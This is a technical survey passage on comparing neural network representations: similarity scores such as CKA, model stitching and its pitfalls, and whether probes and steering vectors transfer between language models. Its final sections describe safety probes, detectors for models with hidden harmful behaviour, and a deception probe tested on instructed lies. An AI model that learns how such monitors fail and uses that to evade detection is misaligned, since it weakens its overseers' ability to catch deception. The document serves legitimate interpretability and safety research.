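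The largest language model in the benchmark is SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters. Among its fine-tuned copies, CKA's correlation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between outputs was 0.52 for classifying film reviews and 0.08 for judging sentence pairs. On the sentence pairs, a score that rotates one representation onto the other before comparing each input's activations had a correlation of 0.66. These results are weak evidence about current commercial models, which are far larger and produce free text.

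### Networks that use different shortcuts

The scores do better when networks differ more drastically. In another *ReSi* test, researchers planted a shortcut in the training data, such as a dot whose colour revealed the image's label. They trained three groups of five networks, varying how reliable the shortcut was between groups, and computed representations on test inputs with random shortcuts. A good score should rate networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups.

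*ReSi* summarises the result as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair scores higher than every mixed pair. Of the 105 pairs, 30 are same-group pairs, so random scores would give an area of about 0.29.

CKA reached 1.00 for a ResNet, a standard convolutional image classifier, trained on the ImageNet subset. On the two language tasks, it reached 0.94 and 0.87 for SmolLM2 but only 0.59 and 0.38 for BERT. The 0.38 was for film reviews, where the best scores reached only 0.64. A similarity score can therefore show that a network relies on a different feature when accuracy on ordinary data might not, but it can also fail to detect this.

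These groups differ by design, and the researchers dropped groups whose accuracies weren't clearly separated. The test therefore shows that a score can detect large differences in what networks learned, but not how well it would detect the smaller differences that arise by accident between two ordinary training runs.

### Comparing very different image networks

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) found much stronger correlations in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 image networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, some trained with labels and some without. They also included untrained versions of several designs. They used 20 datasets, some with altered ImageNet pictures, such as silhouettes, and others with new tasks, such as recognising flowers.

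For each dataset, Bo and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the penultimate layer of each network and compared the classifiers' answers on held-out images. Their measures of behaviour included error consistency, the correlation between output probabilities, and the similarity between confusion matrices. They averaged these measures and correlated the average with each similarity score across all pairs of networks.

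| Score | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity, a common measure in neuroscience, did poorly because it is too flexible. A linear map from a trained network can predict the activations of an untrained one quite well, although the two behave very differently. Braun and colleagues found a similar weakness in their linear networks, where predictivity depended more on the kind of solution than on the function the network computes.

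The untrained networks probably account for a good part of these results. Suppose the contrast between trained and untrained networks explains 70% of the variance in a score and 70% of the variance in behaviour. The correlation between the two will then be 0.70, even if the score can't predict which trained networks behave alike. Bo and colleagues measured how well each score separated the two groups, in units of the spread within groups. Procrustes separated them by 3.73 on average, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. Bo and colleagues point out that the scores that tracked behaviour best also separated trained from untrained networks best. They acknowledge that they studied coarse distinctions and not smaller ones, such as different initial weights.

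Using fitted classifiers also gives certain scores an advantage. Linear CKA is linked to readouts with penalised weights, so it should track the classifiers' agreement if fitting keeps their weights small. Bo and colleagues needed fitted classifiers because most networks have no output for flowers, but they note that other ways of reading out a representation could change which scores do well. The networks' own outputs might have given a different result.

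Their measures of behaviour had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another, compared with 0.58 for the similarity scores. For networks this different, the choice of similarity score matters more than the choice of behavioural measure.

### Why the results differ

CKA's correlation with behaviour is 0.66, 0.46 or close to zero, depending on the study. These figures don't contradict each other, because the studies tested different uses of the scores.

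The range of networks compared probably matters most to how well a score predicts behaviour. Some variation in a score is unrelated to behaviour, and this noise weakens the correlation more when the networks behave similarly. If a score has a correlation of 0.90 with behaviour across a diverse set of networks, the correlation drops to 0.38 when differences in behaviour are a fifth as large and the noise is unchanged. Bo and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, whereas *ReSi* varied only the seed in its tests against outputs, so that no other difference between networks could explain the results.

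Accuracy can vary so little between seeds that a similarity score has no meaningful differences to predict. The 100 image classifiers that Ding and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 90.2% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so two of them typically differ by about 0.3 points. Suppose exactly one of two such networks is right on 8% of the 10,000 test images. Even if both would be equally accurate on unlimited data, the choice of test images alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.3 points. Differences this small are weak evidence that one network is more accurate than the other, so failing to predict them may not be a flaw in the score.

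How well a score predicts behaviour can depend on which behaviour is measured, even for the same networks. For a smaller vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, CKA's correlation was −0.17 with the difference in accuracy, 0.52 with the disagreement rate and 0.81 with Jensen-Shannon divergence. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the output probabilities, so a small change in that layer usually means a small change in the probabilities. The disagreement rate counts only changes in the predicted label, which occur when an input crosses a boundary between classes, and the difference in accuracy also ignores which inputs changed.

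How well a score predicts behaviour also depends on the layer. On HANS, CKA's correlation was 0.66 at the seventh of BERT's 12 layers and 0.19 at the last, while PWCCA's was 0.65 and 0.57. A likely reason for CKA's drop is that fine-tuning makes the distinction between the three answers dominate the last layer. All the copies share that distinction, and CKA gives most of its weight to the strongest directions.

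Both *ReSi* and Bo and colleagues concentrated on the end of the network. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which proposes a new family of scores, explains that *ReSi* uses the last hidden layer because it feeds the classifier and so ties the comparison to the model's observed behaviour. That choice is sensible for predicting outputs on the same inputs. The HANS results suggest that a middle layer may be more informative about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, although nobody could have known in advance that the seventh would be best for CKA. In the smaller BERT models, the seventh of eight layers was also best for CKA on antonyms (0.32), but the sixth was slightly better on numbers (0.26 against 0.25).

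Finally, a score can use the same inputs as the test of behaviour or different ones. Bo and colleagues computed both from the same dataset. Ding and colleagues tested whether scores computed on clean photographs predicted accuracy on corrupted ones, so the representations they compared didn't reflect the effects of corruption. Their near-zero correlations don't show that scores computed on the corrupted photographs would also have failed to predict accuracy.

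### Validating a score on your own networks

If the behaviour of interest is easy to measure, there is no need to predict it from a similarity score, because comparing outputs is easier and more direct. A score is more useful when it might reveal differences that nobody has tested for, or that take a lot of work to test, so researchers should validate it on differences of that kind. For instance, someone who wants early warning of failures on unfamiliar inputs should check whether scores from ordinary inputs predict disagreement on several unfamiliar sets.

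1. Choose the behaviour and its inputs. For a claim about outputs, use the networks' own outputs and record the disagreement rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence for every pair. Add the difference in accuracy only if accuracy matters in its own right.

2. Collect networks that differ in the way the networks of interest differ. To judge whether fine-tuning has changed a model, use fine-tuned versions of that model with different data and seeds. Untrained networks and unrelated architectures will raise the correlation without showing that the score can do this job. Ten networks are a bare minimum, since one odd run among ten can produce a correlation of 0.48.

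3. Include a few networks with a known difference, such as a planted shortcut or a backdoor. Random variation between seeds may not produce the failure that matters most, and without an example of it we can't tell whether the score would notice.

4. Fix the score, the layer, the preprocessing and the inputs before looking at the results. If it is necessary to search over layers, choose the layer with one set of networks and report the result for another. Check that behaviour varies by more than the choice of test inputs would produce.

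5. Compute the score and the difference in behaviour for every pair, plot them against each other, and calculate both rank correlations. The plot will show whether one network is responsible for the result. Repeat the calculation with each network left out in turn, and separately within each group if the set contains several kinds of network.

6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling networks, as Ding and colleagues did, instead of pairs. When a network comes up twice in a sample, leave out the pair it forms with itself, because its perfect score and zero disagreement would inflate the correlation. To test for any relation at all, shuffle the names of the networks in the table of scores, keep the table of behaviour as it is, and recompute the correlation many times. This keeps the dependence between pairs that share a network.

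7. Check the high scores separately. A score can be informative only when it is nearly perfect, as Almudévar and Ortega found for reconstruction between layers. A rank correlation over all pairs would rate such a score as mediocre. Choose a threshold on some of the networks, then count how many pairs of other networks exceed it and still disagree more than the application allows.

The last count is the most useful for making a decision. Suppose 12 pairs have a CKA above the threshold, and three of them disagree more than retrained copies normally do. A high CKA would then be falsely reassuring in about a quarter of cases, even if the overall correlation were strong. If none of the 12 pairs disagreed that much, the true rate could still be as high as 22% for independent pairs, and higher for these pairs because they share networks.

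## Model stitching as a test of sameness

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, and tests whether the joined network still works. By contrast, researchers compute a similarity score without using the later layers of either network, so they have to check it against behaviour separately.

### The procedure

Take two trained networks and choose a layer in each. Freeze all the weights, run each input through the sender up to its chosen layer, pass the activations through a small map $s$, and feed the result to the receiver's remaining layers:

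$$\text{joined}(x) = B_{>\ell}\big(s(A_{\le\ell}(x))\big).$$

Here $A_{\le\ell}$ is the sender's early layers and $B_{>\ell}$ is the receiver's late ones. Training changes only the map, which is normally affine: it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The same map applies at every image position in a convolutional network and to every token in a transformer, so it can recombine neurons but can't move information between positions. Between two layers with 64 filters, the map has 4,160 parameters, compared with about 11 million in ResNet-18, the image classifier used in many of these experiments.

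The last step is to compare the joined network's error on held-out inputs with that of the receiver alone. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the increase in error the stitching penalty. If the receiver misclassifies 5% of images and the joined network 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points.

The test is informative only if the map is simple. Some map is necessary, because without one even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons would fail. But if the receiver's layers are retrained as well, almost any sender will pass. Bansal and colleagues found that such fine-tuning can fail to distinguish a trained sender from an untrained one. When they trained only the small map, an untrained sender gave a high penalty, especially at late layers.

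The outcome also depends on how well the map is trained. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik and colleagues trained maps between the same two networks from 50 random starting points and from 50 that already matched the activations as closely as possible. Some of the random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while the matched starts did consistently well. The measured accuracy is therefore a lower limit on what the best map could achieve, and a failed join may only show that training didn't find a good map.

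### What the map learns to match

Researchers train the map towards one of three main targets.

| Target | What it forgives | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | Any change in the activations, and any change in which mistakes the network makes, as long as accuracy stays high | Loss of information about the label |
| The receiver's outputs | Any change in the activations that leaves the outputs alone | Different probabilities, including on inputs that the receiver gets wrong |
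| The receiver's activations | Differences in weak directions, even if the later layers depend on them | Differences in strong directions, even if the later layers ignore them |

The third target, direct matching, needs no labels and no gradient descent. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the sender's and receiver's activations, the best linear map is the least-squares solution $X^{+}Y$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. The late layers are used only afterwards, to test the joined network.

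Whether a join succeeds can depend on the target used to train the map. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched networks that differed only in their seeds. When the map was trained to reproduce the receiver's outputs, a small ResNet kept nearly all of its accuracy at most layers, and the worst join reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy. With direct matching, accuracy was fairly good at many layers but collapsed at several others. Training on true labels gave results that correlated highly with those from training on the receiver's outputs. However, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that these two targets can give quite different results.

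Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a compromise called functional latent alignment. The map learns to match the receiver's activations at the join and at every later layer up to the one before the classifier. An error at the join adds to the loss only once if the next layers remove it, but adds more at each layer if they amplify it.

### What stitching adds to a similarity score

Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether two networks capture the same visual information in different forms. Csiszárik and colleagues asked the more practical question of whether one network can do its task with the other's activations. Answering this requires more than a score computed from activations alone.

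For the three-neuron layers in the section on similarity scores, suppose the readout of layer A uses only the second neuron, which carries the label. A least-squares map from layer B to layer A reproduces 98% of the variance in A, but the readout then gets only half the labels right. With a map from layer C, which reproduces just 2% of the variance, it gets every label right. Stitching therefore ranks C above B, the reverse of linear CKA's ranking.

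Bansal and colleagues add that a stitching map can discard irrelevant neurons, which lower CKA. They also argue that a penalty of 3 percentage points has a concrete meaning, unlike the difference between CKA scores of 0.9 and 0.8. Stitching can also give different results in each direction, which a symmetric score can't show.

In their experiments, stitching gave much more uniform results than CKA. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds could be joined at any layer with a penalty of at most about 3 points, although their CKA varied widely and was sometimes close to zero. ImageNet classifiers could use the early layers of self-supervised networks with a penalty of at most about 5 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Senders that had wider layers, or were trained longer or on more data, even improved weaker receivers.

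Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting from the identity map, then trained the map to lower the CKA between the mapped activations and the network's own while keeping the outputs accurate. CKA dropped below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed. In ordinary stitching between ResNets trained from different seeds, CKA between the mapped activations and the receiving network's own averaged 0.92.

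These results are good evidence that a layer with a low CKA can still be fully usable. Bansal and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They call this the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. The test supports this conclusion only if networks with different representations would fail it.

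### Colours, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this with networks known to rely on different features. They gave each handwritten digit from MNIST a coloured background. One network was trained to name the digit while the colours varied at random, so it had to use shape, and another was trained to name the colour while the digits varied at random. They then trained and tested the map on images in which each digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to identify the label.

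The colour network could be stitched into the shape network at every layer, and the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. By the usual standard, the two original networks are fully compatible.

The colour network had received images of digits, so its activations might still have contained their shapes. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a sender on patches of solid colour with no digits. The receiver had learned only from grey digits, and its accuracy on MNIST was 99.0%. They trained and tested the map on colour patches, and the joined network classified 100% of them correctly, whichever layer they chose for the join.

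The 100% is higher than the 99.0% because telling ten colours apart is easier than reading handwriting, not because the sender improved the receiver's ability to read digits. But the join still passed even though neither the sender nor its inputs contained any digits. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the map is normally trained on the receiver's own task, but say they had to depart from this practice to rule out leaked shape information. The first experiment, which is much closer to normal practice, supports the same conclusion.

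They then repeated the test without a sending network. For each of ten classes, they picked a random point in activation space and scattered 6,000 training examples around it. These clusters of noise also fitted completely into the digit network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (76.1% accuracy), the result depended on the layer.

| Join placed before | Accuracy on clustered noise | ImageNet sender, bird-song receiver |
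|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Block 2 | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| Block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% |
| Block 4 | 100% | 46.2% |
| Block 5 | 100% | 75.6% |
| Final classifier | 100% | 88.4% |

The last column is for a receiver trained to recognise ten kinds of bird from spectrograms of their songs, which it did with 78.0% accuracy. After stitching, its late layers classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Only stitching before the final classifier gave an accuracy above 78.0%, so this example is weaker than the summary "a bird-song model can be stitched to an ImageNet model" suggests.

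Some joins failed wherever they were made. One sender was trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, so it had to rely more on shape. Joined to the ordinary ImageNet network, it reached at most 49.2% accuracy. With the roles reversed, the join reached 74.3%, well above the 60.2% that the shape-reliant network reached alone. Smith and colleagues think the first join failed mainly because its sender was a weaker classifier, not because it relied on shape.

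Their results also undermine the idea that if a sender raises accuracy, it must be better than the receiver's early layers. On the images with matching colours and digits, the colour network improved the shape network, and at some layers the shape network improved the colour network too, but they can't each be better than the other. Even joining a shape network to itself raised its accuracy, probably because the map had picked up colour information that the network normally ignored.

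Almudévar and Ortega require stitching to work in both directions, but this doesn't solve the problem. The colour and shape networks come close to passing this stricter test at some layers. They should pass it under Almudévar and Ortega's definition of the same information, because colour and shape each determine the label on these images. But the two networks still reach the label by different procedures.

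### How a small map can do so much

Trained classifiers tend to gather the images of each class into a cluster. An affine map can send the centres of ten clusters to any ten points if the centres span nine dimensions. Training the map only has to find a point for each class that the receiver labels correctly, and move the cluster there. This works regardless of what the images in a cluster have in common, or whether the receiver's own early layers would ever produce activations near that point.

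Smith and colleagues support this explanation with two tests. When they spread the noise more widely around each centre, so that the clusters overlapped, the join became less accurate. They also joined a network to itself with all the labels shifted by one, so a 7 counted as an 8. The joined network learned the shifted labels about as well as the original had learned the true ones, especially at later layers. If a successful join meant that two representations contained the same thing, the network would represent 7s and 8s identically and couldn't tell them apart.

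The convolutional maps in these experiments are more constrained than a general affine map because they apply the same weights at every position. That may be one reason the noise didn't fit into the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, though Smith and colleagues also suspect that longer training might have helped.

Just before the final classifier, the receiver imposes no restriction at all. Suppose its last layer computes the scores for $k$ labels as $Wz + c$. If $h$ stands for the sender's activations and the map gives $z = Mh + b$, the joined network computes

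$$WMh + (Wb + c).$$

If the $k$ rows of $W$ are linearly independent, $WM$ can be any matrix with $k$ rows, so the joined network can be any linear classifier on the sender's activations. The test is then a linear probe of the sender, and the best achievable accuracy would be the same with any other such receiver. The 88.4% accuracy with the bird-song receiver shows only that a linear classifier can separate ten classes of ImageNet photographs using the last-layer activations of a network trained on ImageNet.

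At early layers, a patch of solid colour produces nearly the same activations everywhere except near the borders. A map that works position by position can't turn these activations into the outline of a digit, yet the receiver's late layers still give the label "7" for the right colour. The map must therefore produce nearly uniform patterns that lead to each of the ten outputs and are unlike the patterns any real digit produces.

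### Joining distant layers

Researchers already suspected before these experiments that stitching produces such unnatural activations. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and joined every layer of each network to every layer of every network. A layer three quarters of the way through the sender fitted into almost any point in the first three quarters of the receiver, although they had expected it to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. The joined network therefore repeated work it had already done. Joins that skipped forward did worse. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the map alone couldn't explain the result.

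Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. The map may only need to pass on the image's class, which later layers of the sender still contain. Or it may give the receiver unrealistic activations that happen to produce the right answer, which they call hacking. To test for hacking, they measured how far the mapped activations were from the receiver's own. Maps trained on labels usually produced more distant activations than maps trained to match activations, but the gap was too small and inconsistent to show whether the maps were hacking.

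Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found clearer evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. For each layer of the receiver, they trained a detector to distinguish the layer's normal activations from those produced by unrelated images, then applied it to activations that came through the stitching map. With maps trained on labels, the detector could usually separate the mapped activations from normal ones completely, even when the joined network was highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts. For some layers, the detector could tell mapped activations from normal ones even when the layer was joined to itself and the map had started as the identity, which is a perfect solution because it leaves activations unchanged.

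Balogh and Jelasity also used stitching to identify layers. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They then counted how often a layer's best match within the same network was itself, and how often its best match in a network with a different seed was the corresponding layer.

| Score | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
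|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after stitching, map trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy after stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Error of the direct match | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

A stitching map trained on labels often makes a distant layer look like a better match for a layer than the layer itself. This is less serious than it sounds, because when most stitched networks reach nearly full accuracy, tiny differences decide the ranking. But when most pairs of layers score that well, the test is of little use for identifying which layers correspond.

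Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, followed by a test of the joined network's accuracy. With this method, the mapped activations looked abnormal to the detectors only when accuracy was low. The method also did well in tests by Ding and colleagues, where its rank correlation with differences in probe accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across two architectures and three datasets. In the same tests, CKA's lowest correlation was 0.63, and Procrustes distance sometimes showed no significant relation.

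Direct matching may fail because of a strong direction in the activations that the receiver ignores. Even when it produces normal activations on ordinary images, the networks may still use different features. If colour and shape always go together in the data, a map can turn one network's activations for "red" into normal activations for "7" in the receiver.

### Images that the sender represents identically

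Athanasiadis and colleagues try to break such links by changing the images used to train the map. For each training image $x$, they generate another image $x'$ that gives nearly the same activations in the sender:

$$\frac{\|A_{\le\ell}(x') - A_{\le\ell}(x)\|}{\|A_{\le\ell}(x)\|} \le \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small tolerance. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels over 200 steps until the activations match. Anything that the sender's early layers ignore can stay random. They call these images identically represented inputs, train the map on them, and then test the joined network on ordinary images.

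To see why this works, suppose all training images are either red and round or green and square. The sender's only neuron outputs 1 for red and −1 for green, and the receiver's only neuron outputs 1 for round and −1 for square.

| Image | Sender's activation | Receiver's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: red, round | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary: green, square | −1 | −1 |
| Generated: red, round | 1 | 1 |
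| Generated: red, square | 1 | −1 |
| Generated: green, round | −1 | 1 |
| Generated: green, square | −1 | −1 |

On the ordinary images, a map that copies the sender's activation matches the receiver perfectly, so the join would appear flawless under direct matching. On the generated images, the receiver's activation is 1 and −1 equally often for each colour, so the least-squares map fitted to them always returns 0. With that map, the joined network can't distinguish any of the ordinary images, so the join correctly fails.

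The method requires the receiver's outputs or activations as the target. If the target is the true label of the original image, replacing the image changes almost nothing, because the sender's activations and the label stay the same. Athanasiadis and colleagues used this as a check on the generated images. Maps trained on labels performed nearly the same with either set of images on CIFAR-10, but their performance differed noticeably between the two sets on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

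They also measure success differently, comparing the joined network's probabilities with the receiver's own on each test image instead of counting correct labels. For this they use the observed agreement from CAPA, rescaled so that identical outputs always score 1.

The main experiment joins four senders to one receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The senders are the receiver itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network that first learned without labels, and a network trained on images with a few added pixels whose colour indicates the class. The last sender relies so heavily on those pixels that it is barely better than guessing on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its map was trained and tested on images that contained the pixels.

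With ordinary stitching, all four senders agreed closely with the receiver at deep layers, including the one that relied on coloured pixels. This happened with every target, so measuring agreement instead of accuracy didn't expose the difference. With the generated images and a target from the receiver, the pixel-based sender's agreement quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. The other three senders lost less agreement, with the smallest loss for the receiver itself and the largest for the network trained without labels.

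A second experiment tested whether the map can exploit a shortcut that neither network has learned. The sender had learned ten ImageNet classes and the receiver CIFAR-10, and the added pixels appeared only in the images used for stitching. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured reliance on the pixels as the drop in agreement when the pixel patterns were swapped between classes. Ordinary stitching relied on the pixels with every target. With the generated images and a receiver-based target, the reliance was much weaker and often close to zero.

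The method also gave a different result from an earlier study of robust networks, which are trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity reported in 2023 that robust and ordinary networks could be stitched together well with maps trained on labels. With the generated images, joins between robust and ordinary networks lost much more agreement, and two robust networks agreed more than any other combination. Other architectures showed similar patterns, though the effects varied in size.

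Ordinary CKA missed some of the same differences, but CKA computed on the generated images detected them. The two corrected measures still disagreed considerably for some pairs. Athanasiadis and colleagues take this as a sign that stitching captures something CKA doesn't. This is plausible, since only stitching uses the receiver's late layers, but the disagreement doesn't show which measure is right.

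Nobody has a ground truth for how similar two networks are, so no experiment can establish which kind of stitching best reflects that similarity. The experiments rely on cases where most people would expect a particular answer, such as that a network should fit itself and that networks using different features shouldn't fit each other. One version failed the first check. When a large vision transformer trained on the ImageNet subset was joined to itself, a map trained on the generated images to reproduce the receiver's outputs didn't find the trivial solution. No target was best for every architecture, and all the experiments used image classifiers.

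The generated images start as noise and may never come to resemble photographs, so a receiver can respond to them strangely even if it uses the same features as the sender on real images. Even two ordinary networks with different seeds lose some agreement for this reason or a similar one. The method is therefore more convincing when used to rank several senders than when it gives a low score for a single pair.

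### Controls for a stitching experiment

A noise sender tests whether high accuracy at the chosen layer is evidence of similarity. It can consist of random points scattered around one centre per class, as in Smith and colleagues' work, and should use the same kind of map, trained with the same settings. If the noise reaches the receiver's accuracy, class clusters alone are enough to pass at that layer. The ImageNet network needs this control at every join, because noise failed before the second block and passed before the third. An untrained sender is also useful, but it tests only whether the map can build a usable representation by itself.

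The opposite control is a copy of the receiver trained from another seed. It shows how much performance a join normally loses when two networks have the same design and training data. If the copy also fails, the likely cause is the training of the map, and the failure of the network under test is only weak evidence of a difference. Joining the receiver to itself is a simpler check, because a perfect map is known to exist.

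The next check is to train the map as usual, then test it on held-out images where the suspected shortcut feature is missing or swapped between classes. The retrained copy is needed here too as a comparison, because a map can learn a shortcut that neither network uses. If both joins perform much worse on these images, the map probably learned the shortcut. If only the join with the network under test performs worse, the difference more likely comes from that network.

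Finally, it helps to compare the joined network with the receiver input by input, and to look separately at the inputs the receiver gets wrong. Overall agreement is a weak test, because a join that passes on only the true label agrees with a 95% accurate receiver on 95% of inputs. Such a join never repeats the receiver's mistakes on the other 5%, whereas one that preserves more of the receiver's normal processing should repeat some of them.

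Here are invented results for a receiver with 95% accuracy. For the noise, each test image is paired with a random point from its class.

| Source of the early layers | Accuracy | Receiver's mistakes repeated | Agreement with the receiver, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained copy of the receiver | 94% | 45% | 88% |
| Network under test | 94% | 6% | 31% |
| Clustered noise | 99% | 0% | – |

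The network under test is as accurate a replacement as the retrained copy, but noise is more accurate than both. The other two columns suggest that the tested network's early layers supply little more than the label, and that they get it from the shortcut. If the network's figures had been close to the retrained copy's in all three columns, the case for interchangeable layers would be much stronger, at least for inputs like those tested.

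## Whether a finding about one model holds for another

People usually compare two models because they have learned something about one and want to apply it to the other. Which comparison helps depends on what they have learned.

| Finding about model A | What must be the same in model B | Test on model B |
|---|---|---|
| A behavioural evaluation, such as how often A refuses dangerous requests | The outputs on that kind of input | Run both models on those inputs and count the disagreements, or simply repeat the evaluation. |
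| A probe that detects a property | A direction that separates the same cases, in the place where the probe looks for it | Apply A's probe to labelled cases from B, next to a probe trained on B. |
| A steering vector, which changes behaviour when added to the activations | The effect of the added direction on the later layers | Add the vector while B writes, and compare B's own vector and a random one. |
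| A labelled feature, such as "mentions of chess" | The inputs that activate the feature | Check whether the label still describes the inputs that activate it most. |
| A claim about a mechanism | The intermediate steps and their effects | Alter the corresponding step in each model and compare how the outputs change. |

Passing a harder one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the easier ones. A steering vector can fail in a model where a probe for the same property works, and two models can share a mechanism but differ in their last step.

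### How to move a direction

If B is a fine-tuned version of A, the two have the same layers and neurons, so one can try A's probe or steering vector on B unchanged. Otherwise one first needs a map between their activations, fitted on texts that both models have read. Probes and steering vectors then move by different rules. Suppose a map $M$ turns B's activations into A's, so that $h_A = h_BM$. A probe with weights $w$ gives the score

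$$h_A w = h_B(Mw),$$

so its weights in B are $Mw$. Adding a steering vector $v$ to A's activations corresponds to adding $vM^{-1}$ to B's, because $(h_B + vM^{-1})M = h_A + v$.

If B's activations are ten times as large as A's but otherwise identical, the probe's weights must be divided by ten and the steering vector multiplied by ten to work in B. If the map from A to B stretches some directions more than others, using the probe's rule for the steering vector, or the reverse, also changes the vector's direction. The two rules agree only when the map is a rotation.

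### Safety probes on a model's successors

The simplest case is a probe trained on a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and reused on models developed from it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate safe requests from unsafe ones. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to the developer's chat version of the same model and to a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text generated by its reasoning model R1.

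The 450 training prompts came from XSTest, a set whose safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos measured the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. On held-out types of prompt, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 for the base models, and the change on their successors ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. On a second prompt set, OR-Bench, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

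The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while every score shifts. At the default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the R1 versions. The AUC barely changed, but reusing the threshold along with the probe would have produced many more false alarms.

A probe can also transfer well between models without detecting exactly what it is named for. Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the characters of the prompt. This text classifier had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, well below the probes, and 0.64 on OR-Bench, where the Llama probe scored only 0.03 higher. Part of what transferred between models was therefore probably a response to alarming language.

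Whether a finding about one model holds for another may depend on whether the two share a base model. Tsatsos cites work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who built detectors for models with hidden harmful behaviour. The detectors worked across models with the same base but not across models with different bases.

### A deception probe across model families

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports that a deception probe can work on a model it wasn't trained on. The three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, have different designs, so their activations aren't directly comparable. Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts, which gives 48 numbers in every model. A probe trained on these numbers in one model separated lies from honest answers in another, with an average AUC of 0.93 over the six pairings of training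 and test model.

The lies came from long role-play instructions and the honest answers from short questions, so a probe could tell them apart by prompt length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. For transfer from Qwen to Phi-3, the AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma suspects that the padding disturbs Phi-3 and treats the question as unresolved. The experiment covered only 24 facts, small models and lies told on instruction. Its results make shared signs of deception worth looking for, but they are weak evidence that a given probe will work on a large model that deceives without being told to.

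Nyoma also tried to steer with a deception direction within one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding it to honest answers did not produce a specific, plausible lie in any of eight cases, and subtracting it from lies never restored the truth. All eight cases would have counted as successes if the only test had been whether the correct word disappeared from the answer, because the steered text had become incoherent. If a direction that detects deception well in one model can't steer that model, there is little reason to expect it to steer another.

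### Steering between two Gemma models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. They used ordinary web text to fit affine maps in both directions between one layer of each model. For each of 20 European languages, they computed a vector from the difference in average activation between that language and English. They measured how often the model answered 163 English prompts in the chosen language. Without steering, it did so at most 1% of the time.

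| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 60% | 7% | 56% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
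| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

The German vector transferred almost perfectly in both directions, while the Czech vector failed in both. In the larger model, the French vector from the smaller model worked far better than the larger model's own. The larger model could therefore be steered into French at that layer, and the fault lay in how its own vector was made or applied. Such a weak baseline makes the transfer look better than it is. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern as French. Without these four languages, the 9B model's averages are 37% for its own vectors and 13% for the transferred ones.

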